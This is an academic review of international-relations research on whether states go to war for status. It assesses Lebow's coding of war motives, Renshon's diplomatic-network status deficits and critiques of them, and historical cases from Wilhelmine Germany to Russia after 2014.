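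Wallace, East, and Volgy and Mayhall added up status inconsistency across the whole system and compared it with the total amount of conflict, so their results do not show whether the slighted states were the ones that fought. Both totals may be high in a year when three slighted states stay at peace and two contented ones go to war. Wallace's 15-year lag is also hard to interpret, because most ministers who felt a slight would have left office by then.

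But differences in design do not explain all of the disagreement. East studied all states from 1946 to 1965, and Volgy and Mayhall did the same for 1950 to 1964. Both compared totals for the whole international system, yet they reached opposite conclusions. With one observation a year, East had 20 observations and Volgy and Mayhall had 15, so a single large war, such as the Korean War, could have greatly affected either result.

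### Lebow's count of motives

Richard Ned Lebow avoided the problem of measuring status by asking why each war began. For *The Past and Future of War*, he collected the interstate wars since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one great, rising or dominant power. These were 94 of roughly 150 interstate wars. He then read histories and documents and assigned one or more motives to the states that started each war.

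Of the 107 motives Lebow assigned, 62 were standing, 19 security, 11 revenge, 8 material interest and 7 something else. Standing was a motive in about two-thirds of the wars. It figured in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth. Lebow's totals vary slightly from page to page (93 wars or 94, 18 security wars or 19), but the differences are too small to change standing's place as the most common motive.

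These counts support a weaker claim than Dafoe's conclusion that standing or revenge was the main motive in 73 of the 94 wars. That figure adds the 62 wars with standing as a motive to the 11 with revenge, so it counts any war with both motives twice. Lebow (2012), in *Why Nations Fight*, also describes standing as "a primary or secondary motive" in the 62 wars, so it was not always the main one.

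Lebow tried to bias his coding against his own theory. He coded any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a security war, and where historians seriously disagreed he assigned more than one motive. He counts the First World War under both standing and security, although he believes standing mattered more. He also counts the Spanish-American War of 1898 under both, because President McKinley wanted recognition for the United States as a great power and yellow fever had spread from Cuba to the Gulf states, which Lebow treats as a threat to security. Another reader of the same histories might have left out the yellow fever or counted the sugar trade as a motive.

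The main difficulty with coding motives is that scholars can interpret the same evidence differently. Levy and Renshon disagreed about a single speech by Sazonov, and Lebow had to make such judgements for nearly a hundred wars, knowing which answer his theory predicted. Renshon has good reason to welcome Lebow's result, but he remarks that even sympathetic readers might doubt that status was the dominant motive in 58 per cent of cases and security in only 18 per cent.

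Even if its wars were coded perfectly, Lebow's list could not show that a desire for standing makes war more likely, because it contains no crises that ended peacefully. If leaders wanted standing in nine-tenths of all crises but in only two-thirds of those that led to war, then crises over standing were *less* likely than others to end in war. Lebow also counts only the motives of states that started wars, and he acknowledges that security would matter much more if he had included the states they attacked.

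Lebow's (2026) *Introduction* to *Why Nations Still Fight* describes a new list of 88 uses of force since 1945, including interventions as well as wars. He now codes immediate goals separately from the underlying motives of fear, interest and honour. This is an improvement because a government may want a province for the sake of its standing, and the old scheme did not code the goal of gaining the province separately. The list still omits crises that ended without the use of force. Lebow does not test for statistical significance because he says he has all the cases rather than a sample, and he leaves readers to decide how meaningful the percentages are.

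### From embassies to a deficit

In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) returned to counting diplomats, but he included small states and used new measures of both status and the group in which a state seeks it. He treated diplomatic missions from 1817 onward as a network, with an arrow from each sending state to the receiving state.

Earlier researchers had mostly measured a state's status by the number of diplomatic missions it received, so a mission from Togo counted as much as one from the United States. Renshon wanted missions from high-status states to count for more. Each state's score would then depend on the scores of the states that sent it missions, so he used PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. Every state starts with the same score and divides it equally among the states to which it sends missions. Each state's new score is the sum of what it receives,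 and the process repeats until the scores stop changing.

Suppose there are four states. W sends a mission only to X, X sends missions to W and Z, Y sends one to W, and Z sends them to W and Y. The scores settle at 4 for W, 4 for X, 2 for Z and 1 for Y. X, Y and Z each host one mission, but X scores four times as much as Y because the mission it hosts comes from W. X also scores the same as W, which hosts three. Google's version adds a small fixed score for every page, which makes little difference here.

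Barry O'Neill, in Levy and colleagues, doubts that this weighting follows from the definition of status, since a simple count of missions already combines the views of the whole group. Renshon replies that high-status states have more power to confer status by recognising others. That is reasonable, but PageRank identifies those states from the missions alone. Robert Trager notes that it ranks Bavaria first in the world in 1817 and England fifth, although Bavaria had recently lost territory at the Congress of Vienna, where it played almost no part. The German states exchanged many missions with one another and with the great powers, and Trager suspects that PageRank cannot distinguish the German states from the great powers.

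Renshon used a community-detection algorithm to identify each state's competitors. It finds groups of states that have many diplomatic missions with one another and few with outsiders, because he assumes that governments can afford only so many embassies and concentrate them on their peers. He considers the results plausible for the Cold War, when the groups match the American and Soviet spheres of influence. They look less plausible for 1817, when the algorithm grouped Austria with neither the German states nor the great powers, although it belonged with both.

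Renshon then ranked the states in each community by material capabilities and by status, and took the difference between the two ranks as the deficit. A state that is third in capabilities and fifth in status has a deficit of two places. This measures the grievance only indirectly, since he assumes that governments expect their status to match their capabilities.

Finally, he found that states with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and militarized interstate disputes, which are recorded cases of one state threatening, displaying or using force against another. Deficits within a state's own community predicted conflict better than deficits in the world as a whole. The association is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong, but significance is not a measure of how large the effect is or how many wars it accounts for. *Fighting for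 Status*, Renshon's 2012 doctoral dissertation, had described states with less status than their capabilities warranted as "overwhelmingly more likely" to initiate disputes at almost every level of intensity.

### Which states and which years

Local status deficits raise the probability that small states will start both disputes and wars but, as Kathleen Powers notes in Levy and colleagues, they seem to have no effect on whether major powers start disputes. Renshon separately compared major powers only with one another and concluded that status concerns matter to them too. Powers finds the results for major powers unstable. Renshon accepts that the link is weaker for them and thinks his experiments help to explain why, since participants who felt powerful reacted less to a threat to their status.

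Trager also found that status deficits have no effect on conflict before the First World War but a robust effect in each later period. This fits the theory poorly, because historians usually think governments cared most about status in the years before 1914. Lebow attributed 21 of 24 nineteenth-century wars to standing, and Renshon's own studies of Germany and Russia concern decisions made before war began in 1914.

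The two gaps may have one cause. Far fewer states existed in the nineteenth century, and major powers made up a larger share of them, so an effect confined to small states would be hard to see. Errors like the one about Bavaria would also hide a real effect. But the later association may instead have little to do with status. Dozens of colonies became independent after 1945. A new state may host few embassies because other governments have not yet opened them, and it may also have a disputed border. It would then appear in the data as having a status deficit and starting disputes, even if nobody in its government felt slighted.

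### A ranking of five states

Trager also asks whether some of the results follow from how Renshon defines a status deficit. A state has a deficit if it ranks higher in power than in status, so states with deficits will tend to be powerful, whatever their leaders feel about their status. A hypothetical community of five states shows how much this could matter.

| State | Rank in power | Rank in status | Deficit |
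|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose that none of these governments cares about status, and that stronger states start more disputes because they can send troops farther. A starts five disputes in a decade, B four, C three, D two and E one. A and B, the two states with deficits, average 4.5 disputes, and the other three average 2. An analyst comparing the two groups would conclude that a deficit more than doubles the number of disputes a state starts.

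Trager's own example concerns which states get attacked. Renshon found that dissatisfied states attack states of roughly equal status, while satisfied states attack states of lower status, and that dissatisfied states choose relatively weaker opponents. Trager wonders whether the same pattern would appear if states picked their targets at random, and in this community it does. If each state is equally likely to attack any of the other four, the average target of A or B is 1.9 places weaker than its attacker and 0.6 places higher in status. The average target of C, D or E is 1.25 places stronger than its attacker and 0.4 places lower in status. The two groups' targets differ in the direction that Renshon's theory predicts, even though no state chose its target for the sake of rank.

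Comparing states of equal power removes much of this problem. If two states both rank third in power, but one ranks second in status and the other fifth, their power cannot explain why one fights more. In such comparisons, however, the state with the larger deficit always has the lower status. If it fights more, it may be trying to close the gap, as Renshon believes, or it may have fewer embassies, and so fewer people on hand to settle a quarrel before it turns violent.

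Rising power is harder to rule out as an explanation. If B overtakes A in power, B's status deficit grows from two places to three even though no embassy has opened or closed. Power transition theory also predicts conflict when a state rises. Trager notes that Renshon discusses this possibility in his theory, but that the statistics do not show whether the deficit or the change in power leads to conflict.

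In his response to the reviewers, Renshon agreed with Trager that the community-detection algorithm needs improvement, and he defended PageRank. He did not address the argument that a deficit partly measures power, or the effect of rising power. A better measure of status would not resolve either objection, because both concern the power half of the calculation.

### Whether fighting raises a state's rank

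Renshon separately tested whether conflict improves a state's status, and found that both starting a conflict and winning one brought substantial gains over the next five and ten years. According to Joslyn Barnhart in Levy and colleagues, states that started a conflict and won gained only moderately more than states that started one. Barnhart notes that the gains from starting a conflict may simply reflect victories, because dissatisfied states seem to choose fights they can easily win.

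Powers also notes that Renshon's data let him measure the rewards of winning only in the world as a whole, not within each community. A victory might raise a state's world ranking without impressing its neighbours.

Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, argues that the apparent gain in diplomatic rank from starting disputes comes from a statistical mistake. Strong states may both start more disputes and rise in rank for other reasons, so researchers have to control for strength. They usually use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. Ward finds that the effect of an extra unit of capability on rank varies, although researchers usually assume it is constant.

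A small example shows how this assumption can produce a false result. Suppose two states are weak, two are middling and two are strong, with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Over five years the weak and middling states stay where they are, and both strong states rise three places. One strong state started a dispute during that time, and the other five states did not. Since the two strong states rose equally, the dispute made no difference.

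An analyst who assumes a linear relationship will miss this. The straight line that best fits the five peaceful states predicts a rise of 2.1 places for a strong state. The state that started the dispute rose 3, so the analyst attributes the remaining 0.9 to the dispute. If the analyst fits a curve instead, it passes through 0, 0 and 3, and the estimated effect of the dispute disappears.

When Ward corrected the real data in this way, the apparent benefit of starting a dispute disappeared and the benefit of winning one shrank. This weakens Barnhart's suggestion that a show of confidence is enough to raise a state's rank. It is less of a problem for Renshon's original argument, which depends on unexpected victories.

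Lebow goes further and argues that since the Second World War even successful wars have stopped bringing states standing. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also cites BBC World Service polls in which respondents most often named Canada and Japan as good influences on the world. But approval differs from status, since a government may defer to a state its citizens dislike. The polls and the embassy data could therefore both be accurate and still support different conclusions.

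Ward's correction applies to what happens after a conflict, so it does not refute the finding that status deficits come before one, but it is a reason to check that finding in the same way. Capabilities are one of the two components of every deficit, and if their relationship with conflict is also nonlinear, some of the effect attributed to deficits may be due to power.

### States that are losing connections

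A government might also resent a fall in status, even if it still ranks as high as its power warrants. Choi (2026, *Journal of Peace Research*) studies "relational status decline," which happens when a state becomes less embedded in several different diplomatic communities. In nearly 200 years of data, states in this kind of decline were significantly more likely to start militarized interstate disputes.

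Choi's method also avoids a weakness in Renshon's by sorting the links between states into communities, rather than the states themselves, so a state can belong to several communities at once. France, for example, might belong to a European community through some of its links and to a West African one through others. If West African governments began to close their embassies in Paris, France would be in decline by this measure even if its power and European links had not changed.

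The measure contains no information about power, so Trager's objection to Renshon's deficits does not apply to it, but a different objection does. Governments often withdraw their diplomats from a country that has begun to threaten them. If that country later attacks, its loss of connections will have come before the conflict without causing it. A researcher would need to separate embassies that closed because of a quarrel from those that closed for unrelated reasons, such as a cut in the sender's budget.

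In an earlier paper, *Where you sit matters*, Choi (2021) found that between 1817 and 2001 states were more likely to start disputes if they occupied a broker position, meaning that they connected states with few direct links to one another. The effect was nearly twice as large as that of military capability. Well-connected states and states that are losing connections thus both start more disputes. A state at the centre of the network could be both, but the result does not fit the simple explanation that diplomatic neglect makes states aggressive.

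The dissertation also found that in 2005 only a few major powers belonged to many communities at once. If this was true in other years, these powers had the most memberships to lose, and the effect of decline may come largely from them. Renshon's deficits, however, seem to matter mainly for small states. The two measures may reflect different grievances, or at least one may reflect something other than a grievance.

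### What an embassy can measure

Diplomatic missions have advantages as evidence of status because they cost money, they are public, and other governments decide where to send them, so a state cannot raise its score just by boasting. Unlike any opinion poll, records of these missions cover both small and large states over almost two centuries.

Embassies are an imperfect measure of status because governments open them for several reasons. Choi notes that an embassy confers recognition but also gathers information about the host country. A state that has just won a war may attract new embassies because other governments admire it or because they want to learn about its military plans. Some of the gain in rank that Renshon found after conflicts could therefore reflect alarm. A state may also host few embassies for reasons unrelated to esteem. Most governments have no formal embassy in Taiwan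 because China objects, though many of them may think highly of Taiwan.

Choi found that between 1970 and 2005 states took cues from other countries when deciding whether to end diplomatic ties. This fits the idea that status depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs. But if ten governments close embassies and nine of them are following the first, a count would treat the closures as ten separate judgements.

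Researchers have tried other measures. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2006), in *Power Positions*, used membership of international organisations between 1885 and 1992 to measure prestige, and found that large differences in prestige reduce conflict. This fits Wohlforth's argument that a clear ranking is peaceful, but it concerns the distance between two states rather than a status deficit, which is the gap between one state's power and its rank. Yu, in *Remeasuring Status*, a master's thesis from 2025, combines diplomatic recognition with capabilities and integration into institutions. This broader measure may describe status better, but it would make deficits harder to calculate because it counts power as part of status. Røren, in *International Security*, doubts that Renshon's proxies and correlations reliably show how status is distributed among states at war, and prefers close case studies.

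Embassy counts are probably least informative about major powers, because nearly every state that can afford an embassy already has one in their capitals. Barnhart asks whether the data would show what Germany gained from the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, when, in Renshon's view, it won a seat at the table and a chance to press others to treat it as a world power. They probably would not, because Britain and France had embassies in Berlin before the crises and kept them afterwards. The change that German leaders cared about would not have altered the number of states with embassies there.

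## Historical cases of states fighting for standing

Unlike embassy counts, the diplomacy of the period gives some indication of what Germany's leaders hoped to gain in Morocco. A case study can include the offers that a government refused and the point at which it gave up, which a list of disputes leaves out.

### Germany, 1897–1911

In 1897 Germany adopted *Weltpolitik*, or world policy, which meant acquiring colonies, building a battle fleet and demanding a say in disputes far from Europe. Bernhard von Bülow, who soon became chancellor, said Germany wanted "a place in the sun". Greve and Levy (2017) use the phrase in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* to show that motives are hard to identify, because Germany could have built the fleet to gain status or to serve strategic and economic ends.

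Germany made threats over Morocco but did not fight. In 1905, while France was taking control of the country, Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to declare his support for its independence, and Germany demanded an international conference. The French premier preferred a private colonial bargain, but the German chancellor, Bülow, insisted on the conference. When it met at Algeciras in 1906, Austria-Hungary was the only great power that supported Germany, and France got most of what it wanted. In 1911, after French troops had marched to Fez, Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, but eventually accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo.

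A government that prefers a public conference to a private bargain probably wants recognition. But German officials also hoped to show France that British support was worthless, and a conference that isolated France would have done that too. This is the best rival explanation for the Moroccan crises. The best rival explanation for the fleet may be domestic politics, since shipbuilding pleased nationalist voters and heavy industry. Germany gained little recognition. The other powers had to consult it about Morocco, but Britain and France drew closer against it.

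Renshon calls the policy "aggressive and irrational" and attributes it mainly to status. Levy replies (in Levy and colleagues) that even if Renshon is right about the motive, the case may show a great power that was *unwilling* to fight for status. Germany could not seriously challenge Britain at sea, and in 1911–12 it gave up the naval race without waiting for an agreement. It moved resources back to the army and enjoyed a temporary détente with Britain.

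Levy's objection limits what the case can prove, but it does not refute the status explanation. A government can want a higher rank enough to pay for battleships but not enough to go to war. The decision suggests that security came before status when the two competed for money, because the army protected Germany from France and Russia and the fleet did not. At least in naval policy, the decision also fits poorly with Ward's prediction that repeated refusals strengthen hardliners.

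### Japan, 1894–95

Japan went to war with China over Korea. Greve and Levy see a wish for European acceptance behind the war, and that wish grew partly out of treaties that the Western powers had imposed on Japan. The treaties exempted Western citizens from Japanese courts, and the Western powers signed such treaties only with states they considered less than fully sovereign. Japanese leaders saw them more as a humiliation than as a danger. In 1872 the future prime minister Ito Hirobumi told an audience in Sacramento that Japan would work to put itself "on an equal basis" with the countries it was learning from. In the 1880s two army staff officers wrote that Japan should "rank with the leading powers" and not with second-rate Western nations. European governments treated colonies as a mark of full sovereignty, so controlling Korea could bring Japan standing as well as coal and iron.

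The war began with a peasant rebellion. In June 1894 the Korean king asked China, his traditional overlord, for troops, and Japan sent its own. The strategist Kawakami Soroku suggested asking Ito for one brigade, normally 2,000 men, but sending a combined brigade of about 8,000. The rebels soon agreed to a truce, but the troops stayed. On 12 July the foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, told his envoy in Seoul to begin "active movement on some pretext", and on 23 July Japanese soldiers seized the king and the capital. Japanese forces quickly drove the Chinese out of Korea and entered Manchuria by October.

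Security is the strongest rival explanation. Russia was building the Trans-Siberian Railway, and a Korea under foreign control would have threatened Japan regardless of how others ranked Japan. Dale Copeland argues that Japan also had an economic motive because its leaders thought their industry would depend on Korean food and markets, although the historian Hilary Conroy judged economic factors negligible. Greve and Levy are inconsistent about how much status mattered. They write that Japan's main goal in reforming Korea was to reduce a security threat, but also that status was equally important in the decision for war, and elsewhere that it was more important than immediate interests in Korea.

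Domestic politics is also hard to rule out as a cause. Mutsu wrote in his memoirs that he saw no significance in Korean reform beyond "political necessity", and he expected a furious public if Japan backed down. Greve and Levy answer that the public was angry about insults to Japan, so status influenced the decision through the voters. They add that even when leaders use the language of humiliation only to sell a war, the public's response shows a concern for status. This is reasonable, but it means sincere and insincere speeches both count as evidence for their explanation.

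Power explains the timing of the war better than status does. The army leader Yamagata Aritomo had opposed fighting in 1873 because Japan was not ready, and again in 1884 because it was too soon. By 1894 Japan had a modern conscript army and a new fleet, while China relied on separate regional forces, some of which still used bows and arrows. Japan had resented its low status throughout this period, so the resentment cannot explain the timing.

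Mutsu was also determined to finish renegotiating the treaty with Britain before any fighting started. Britain signed a new treaty on 16 July, a week before Japan seized the Korean palace, and agreed to give up its citizens' exemption from Japanese courts within a few years. Japan therefore won its most concrete recognition by diplomacy, and Mutsu's haste suggests he thought a war might endanger the treaty. Greve and Levy could reply that the army wanted the rank of a great power, and that legal equality did not yet give Japan that rank.

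The victory did bring Japan some of that rank. S.C.M. Paine, a historian whom Greve and Levy cite, writes that Europe recognised an Asian state as a great power and sovereign equal for the first time. But within a week of the peace treaty in April 1895, Russia, Germany and France together pressed Japan to give up the Liaodong Peninsula, which it had just won from China. They evidently took Japan seriously as a threat, but they did not let it keep its conquests, although they kept their own. Greve and Levy think the episode increased Japan's dissatisfaction and contributed to its war with Russia ten years later.

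### The Scramble for Africa

At the end of the nineteenth century, European states conquered or annexed more than 95 per cent of Africa. Barnhart (2013), in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, calls this an international race for prestige. She argues that Britain, France, Germany and Italy took vast areas even though they acknowledged that the colonies would be costly to acquire and hold.

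In her account, such a race usually starts when a state suffers a public humiliation, such as a surprising defeat, and expects others to listen to it less. To limit the damage, it invests in something the group admires, which at that time meant colonies. The leading state will match the investment only if the challenger is close enough in rank to overtake it, and is more likely to do so if other states have already joined in. The value of another colony then depends on how much rivals seem to want colonies, regardless of what the land is worth. At first the European states wanted to show that they could easily take and hold land overseas, but later they competed over who had the most.

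According to a review published by ISSF, Barnhart's later study of the Scramble for Africa traces German expansion to a British snub. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck asked Britain to accept German control of Angra Pequeña, a bay in what is now Namibia, and Britain refused. Bismarck then took the bay, Togo and Cameroon. Barnhart also argues that French expansion in the Congo had no convincing economic, strategic or domestic purpose. Her sources suggest that French and German leaders felt humiliated and explicitly linked this to their need for colonies.

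The sequence fits Barnhart's theory, but Bismarck took the colonies in 1884, an election year in which colonies were popular with German voters. Fear of exclusion could also have produced a race, since a government that expected its rivals to close their colonies to foreign trade had reason to claim even worthless-looking land quickly, and each claim would have made the others hurry. Barnhart's stronger evidence is that the object of competition changes over time. Colonies have since lost their prestige, while states have competed over nuclear arsenals and moon landings.

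Germany gained some recognition by hosting the 1884–85 conference at which the powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory. But in 1897, thirteen years after Bismarck's first colonial claims, Bülow was still asking for a "place in the sun".

### Humiliation and third parties

Barnhart then looked for the same pattern over a much longer period, expanding and recoding an existing record of territorial changes to cover 1816 to 2000. Great powers that had lost territory against their will in humiliating circumstances were more likely to try to seize territory afterwards, but they mainly targeted weaker third parties and rarely the state that had humiliated them. France, for example, expanded in Africa and Asia after losing Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871. Barnhart explains that a great power has a lot to lose from a second humiliation, so it looks for a safer way to show that it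 is still a great power.

The choice of weaker targets suggests calculation more than anger, though anger may still explain why the government wants to attack at all.

The pattern has other possible explanations. A state that has lost a province may want another to replace its taxes and recruits, or may want to show that it will still fight. Some states also both lose and seize territory often simply because they are often at war. Barnhart's *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* includes separate analyses of reputation for resolve, of recovering military strength and of how active each state was. It also compares each country with itself over time. Comparing France after 1871 with France before 1870 removes any lasting difference between France and other countries, such as Austria, but not the effects of changes that happened at about the same time as the defeat,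 such as cheaper steamships or a new regime in Paris.

In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, Barnhart (2020) places Germany's reaction to its defeat in the First World War in the same pattern. She writes that humiliated states use aggression to restore their image in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. A government can satisfy its own citizens this way without impressing foreigners.

### Whether victory impresses anyone

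*The Illusion of International Prestige* (Mercer 2017) argues that states should not make sacrifices for prestige, because they usually don't gain any. Jonathan Mercer's case is the South African War, or Boer War, of 1899 to 1902, which Britain won against two small republics. In his account, policymakers treat their own pride or shame in their country as evidence of its prestige, instead of studying what foreigners think of it. They also discount the prestige of other states. A French minister, for example, might put a British victory down to the weakness of the Boers. Mercer chose a case in which prestige should have been easy to win. If even Britain's friends were not impressed, its adversaries were unlikely to be.

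This would answer Powers's question about why states keep fighting for rank if it never works. If leaders take their own pride as proof of success, they will never discover that the policy has failed, and states can repeat the mistake for centuries.

The Boer War is a poor test of Renshon's theory, however, because the theory depends on unexpected victories. Britain was the world's leading naval power and took more than two and a half years to defeat opponents whose population was a tiny fraction of its own, so observers had little reason to think more highly of it afterwards. Japan's victory over China in 1895, by contrast, surprised many people, and Europeans did revise their opinion of Japan.

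In *Rational Illusions*, Beaumont (2025) describes how British politicians disagreed about the war's effect on Britain's status. Some thought that projecting power over such a distance had raised it, while others thought that "uncivilized" methods, including concentration camps for Boer civilians, had lowered it. Beaumont concludes that governments can win "status competitions of their own making", which foreigners may not know about. In the 2000s, for example, the British government called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament while it was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few foreigners accepted the claim, but it helped to reassure the government's anti-nuclear supporters. A war for prestige might therefore benefit a government at home even if Mercer is right about foreign opinion.

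### Russia after Crimea

Pål Røren disagrees with Mercer and argues that war can win recognition from some groups of states and lose it in others. In *The Belligerent Bear*, Røren calls a group's shared assumptions about what is prestigious its *status order*. When Canada took on the job of carrying American nuclear weapons on its aircraft, its status rose in NATO and fell among the non-aligned states.

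Røren examined whether Russia's status changed after it annexed Crimea and first invaded eastern Ukraine in 2014. This did not require showing that Russia had acted for the sake of status. He treated the United States as the gatekeeper to great-power status, so he searched opinion articles in five leading American newspapers from 2010 to mid-2019 for terms such as "great power" and "empire". The search returned 11,158 articles, of which 544 were relevant.

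Before 2014 most commentators described Russia, often mockingly, as a fallen superpower or a troublesome second-rank power. After the annexation of Crimea they began to write about a reviving empire, and later about a rival great power. In March 2014 Senator John McCain called Russia a gas station and denied that it was a great power on a par with America. By 2016 he was speaking of great power competition with Russia and China. Røren concludes that by 2019 commentators agreed that Russia had joined the great powers.

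Other groups reacted differently. In March 2014 the other seven members of the G-8 suspended Russia for violating the group's principles, and they resisted President Trump's proposals to readmit it in 2018 and 2020. Russia's position in the UN Security Council hardly changed, because it had a veto and the other members needed its cooperation. Røren read transcripts of 29 meetings and interviewed six diplomats, one of whom recalled "hammering Russia on Ukraine in the morning" and continuing with other business in the afternoon.

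Growing Russian power does not explain the change in American opinion very well. Russia's share of the eight major powers' combined economic output was 3 per cent in both 2010 and 2016, and its share of their military spending rose only from 4 to 6 per cent. Russia's 2015 intervention in Syria is a better rival explanation. Røren accepts that Syria contributed but thinks Ukraine mattered more, because it reminded Americans of the Russian and Soviet empires.

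The study is weaker where it relies on opinion articles. Røren considers the United States a hard case because Americans had little reason to grant status to an old adversary. But many of the writers he quotes were criticising President Obama as too soft, and writers who want a tougher policy have good reason to make the adversary look formidable. Calling a state a great power rival may also express alarm without any esteem or deference.

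The order of events is also a difficulty for Røren's argument that public commentary limits what officials can say. He dates the dominance of the "rival great power" view to the end of 2017, when the Trump administration published a security strategy built around it, so the newspapers may have followed the government. They may also have begun calling Russia a great power partly because they were discussing it together with China, whose rise had nothing to do with Crimea. Røren's best evidence of actual recognition is a remark by President Biden, who called the United States and Russia "two great powers" shortly before meeting President Putin in Geneva in 2021, a description that Obama had avoided.

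Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provides a second test. Putin and many foreign experts expected Kyiv to fall within days, and when it did not, several commentators wrote that Russia was no longer a great power. Røren agrees that an ineffective war is unlikely to help Russia's standing among the great powers, but he warns against concluding that it has lost its place among them. Failure in Afghanistan contributed to the Soviet Union's loss of superpower status, but the United States kept that status after Vietnam. He adds that nuclear weapons should help keep Russia near the top, and that early reactions are a poor guide because the mockery of 2014 took years to fade. These cautions are sensible, but together they make his theory difficult to test, because almost any opinion of Russia in the first few years would fit it.

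The introduction to an ISSF roundtable on Barnhart's book finds her themes in the Russian government's justification for the invasion. The government complained that the West had exploited Russia's internal troubles to expand into a sphere of influence that Russia was owed as a historic great power. But a sphere of influence is also a military buffer, and governments choose their public justifications to persuade people.

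### Telling the motives apart

The cases differ in how well they separate status from the other motives for fighting.

| Case | Security | Domestic politics | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1897–1911 | Partly: the fleet did little to protect Germany on land, but the crises might have split Britain from France | Poorly: nationalists wanted both the fleet and a firm line | Poorly: each crisis tested who would back down |
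| Japan, 1894–95 | Poorly: control of Korea served both aims | Poorly: voters were angry about slights to Japan | Partly: Japan wanted to impress Western powers, but also feared looking weak to China again |
| Scramble for Africa | Fairly well where the land had little value | Partly: colonies could win votes | Fairly well: defeating a weak opponent proves little about resolve |
| Russia, 2014 | Poorly: Crimea has a major naval base | Poorly: the annexation was popular | Poorly: it also warned other neighbours |

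Status-seeking is easiest to distinguish from a concern with resolve in Barnhart's cases of attacks on third parties. A government that wanted to convince Germany of its resolve would have gained little by beating a much weaker army in Africa. Such a victory could still support a claim to be a great power, as long as great powers were expected to have colonies. Japan is the hardest case to distinguish from the pursuit of security, because its leaders would have wanted influence in Korea even if no European had known about the war.

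Domestic politics complicates every case, because resentful voters can push even a minister who doesn't care about rank. Beaumont avoids this problem by studying how governments use claims about status to justify policies, rather than what motivated them. Such justifications are easier to document, but they cannot show whether a government would have fought without the status claim. Bülow's insistence on a conference in 1905 is better evidence on that question than his phrase about a place in the sun, but it is still ambiguous because a conference was also a way to isolate France.

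## Ways of seeking status without fighting

Scholars who study status and war usually choose governments that fought or threatened to, so we cannot tell from their cases how often governments seek status by other means. MacDonald and Parent think the whole literature has a similar bias. They find that recent scholars agree on a central definition of status and on the claim that pursuing it tends to produce conflict. They call this agreement a sign of progress but also an obstacle to it, because the field may be overlooking ways status helps states cooperate and avoid conflict.

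They also argue that the agreed definition hides a contradiction between standing and membership. Only one state can rank first, but five states can all join a group that admits any country that takes its disputes to court, and they have to behave peacefully to do so. The risk of losing membership also gives members a reason for restraint, though not always a sufficient one. Russia, for example, kept Crimea after the rest of the G-8 suspended its membership. A group may also expect its members to use force, as the great powers did when they expected one another to hold colonies.

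### Joining, competing and excelling elsewhere

Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko use social identity theory to classify the ways a state can raise its status. Under *social mobility*, it copies higher-ranked states, hoping they will admit it to their group. Under *social competition*, it tries to beat them at whatever they are admired for. Under *social creativity*, it seeks esteem on a different dimension, or tries to persuade others that a trait they look down on is a merit. For example, if a group of naval powers looks down on a state, it could adopt their laws and manners, build a bigger fleet than theirs, or build the world's best hospitals and argue that hospitals matter more than fleets.

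Only competition directly threatens the position of the states at the top. Creativity does not challenge the existing ranking, but it raises a state's status only if other states come to value the new dimension. If they do not, the government has won a competition of its own making, of the kind Beaumont describes, and will impress only its own citizens.

Larson and Shevchenko's best-known case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. His "new thinking" replaced the doctrine that capitalism and socialism were bound to clash. *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, an essay by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, lists its principles, including the growing interdependence of states, the gradual elimination of nuclear weapons and the idea that no country can be secure unless others are.

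The Soviet Union had good economic reasons to retreat from the arms race, but it could have done so with a more conventional programme of reform. Larson and Shevchenko (2003) argue in *Shortcut to Greatness* that Gorbachev's "new thinking" offered a way to raise Soviet status during the retreat. Competing with American weapons had become very expensive, and copying the West would have left the Soviet Union trying to join an established group of richer countries. By proposing principles for a new world order, it could claim moral and political leadership without matching American wealth. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev told most of the world's governments at the United Nations General Assembly that he would cut 500,000 troops.

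Fear of war is the main alternative to status as an explanation for Gorbachev's troop cuts and universal principles. In *Perestroika and New Thinking*, he recalls that people everywhere begged him to prevent a war, and that more weapons had not made the country safer. Fear of war would also explain why the cuts were public, since a public cut reassures an adversary. But in the same passage he credits the Soviet Union with taking the first steps towards changing the foundations of international politics, which is a claim to leadership. He probably had both motives. Status explains the grand universal principles better than it explains the cuts.

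Gorbachev won great admiration abroad and the Nobel Peace Prize in 1990, but much of the esteem went to him personally, and the Soviet Union broke up a year later. The case shows that a government can pursue status by retreating, but not that a state can keep a high rank that way.

### Which strategy a state will choose

Russia later tried several strategies in less than twenty years. *Prestige Matters*, a 2010 policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, describes how Russia and China reformed in the 1990s but remained outside prestigious Western-led institutions. Both then tried to compete with the United States for prestige, without much success. After the September 2001 attacks, President Putin presented Russia as an equal partner in the war on terror. He shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia and closed Russian bases in Cuba and Vietnam. The United States did not treat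 Russia as an equal, and in 2008 Russian troops entered Georgia.

The classification can describe each of these changes afterwards, but a theory should also predict them. Scholars who use it generally expect states to compete when the higher-status group looks closed to them. Ward disputes this in *Lost in Translation* (2017), arguing that they have misread social identity theory, which implies little about how persistent refusal to admit a state affects international politics. He argues that status-seeking leads to geopolitical competition when states both treat geopolitically important resources, such as battleships or colonies, as marks of status and have leaders who believe they can change the ranking.

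Anne Clunan, in Wohlforth and colleagues, thinks psychology can help predict how a low-ranked group will respond to its position. In her account, its members are most likely to compete when they see the ranking as both unstable and illegitimate, and more likely to turn to creativity when they see it as stable and legitimate. But the prediction depends on perceptions, which can differ within a country. Before 1914, some Germans may have thought Britain's higher rank was deserved while others thought it undeserved and open to challenge. An analyst would have to know which group would make policy.

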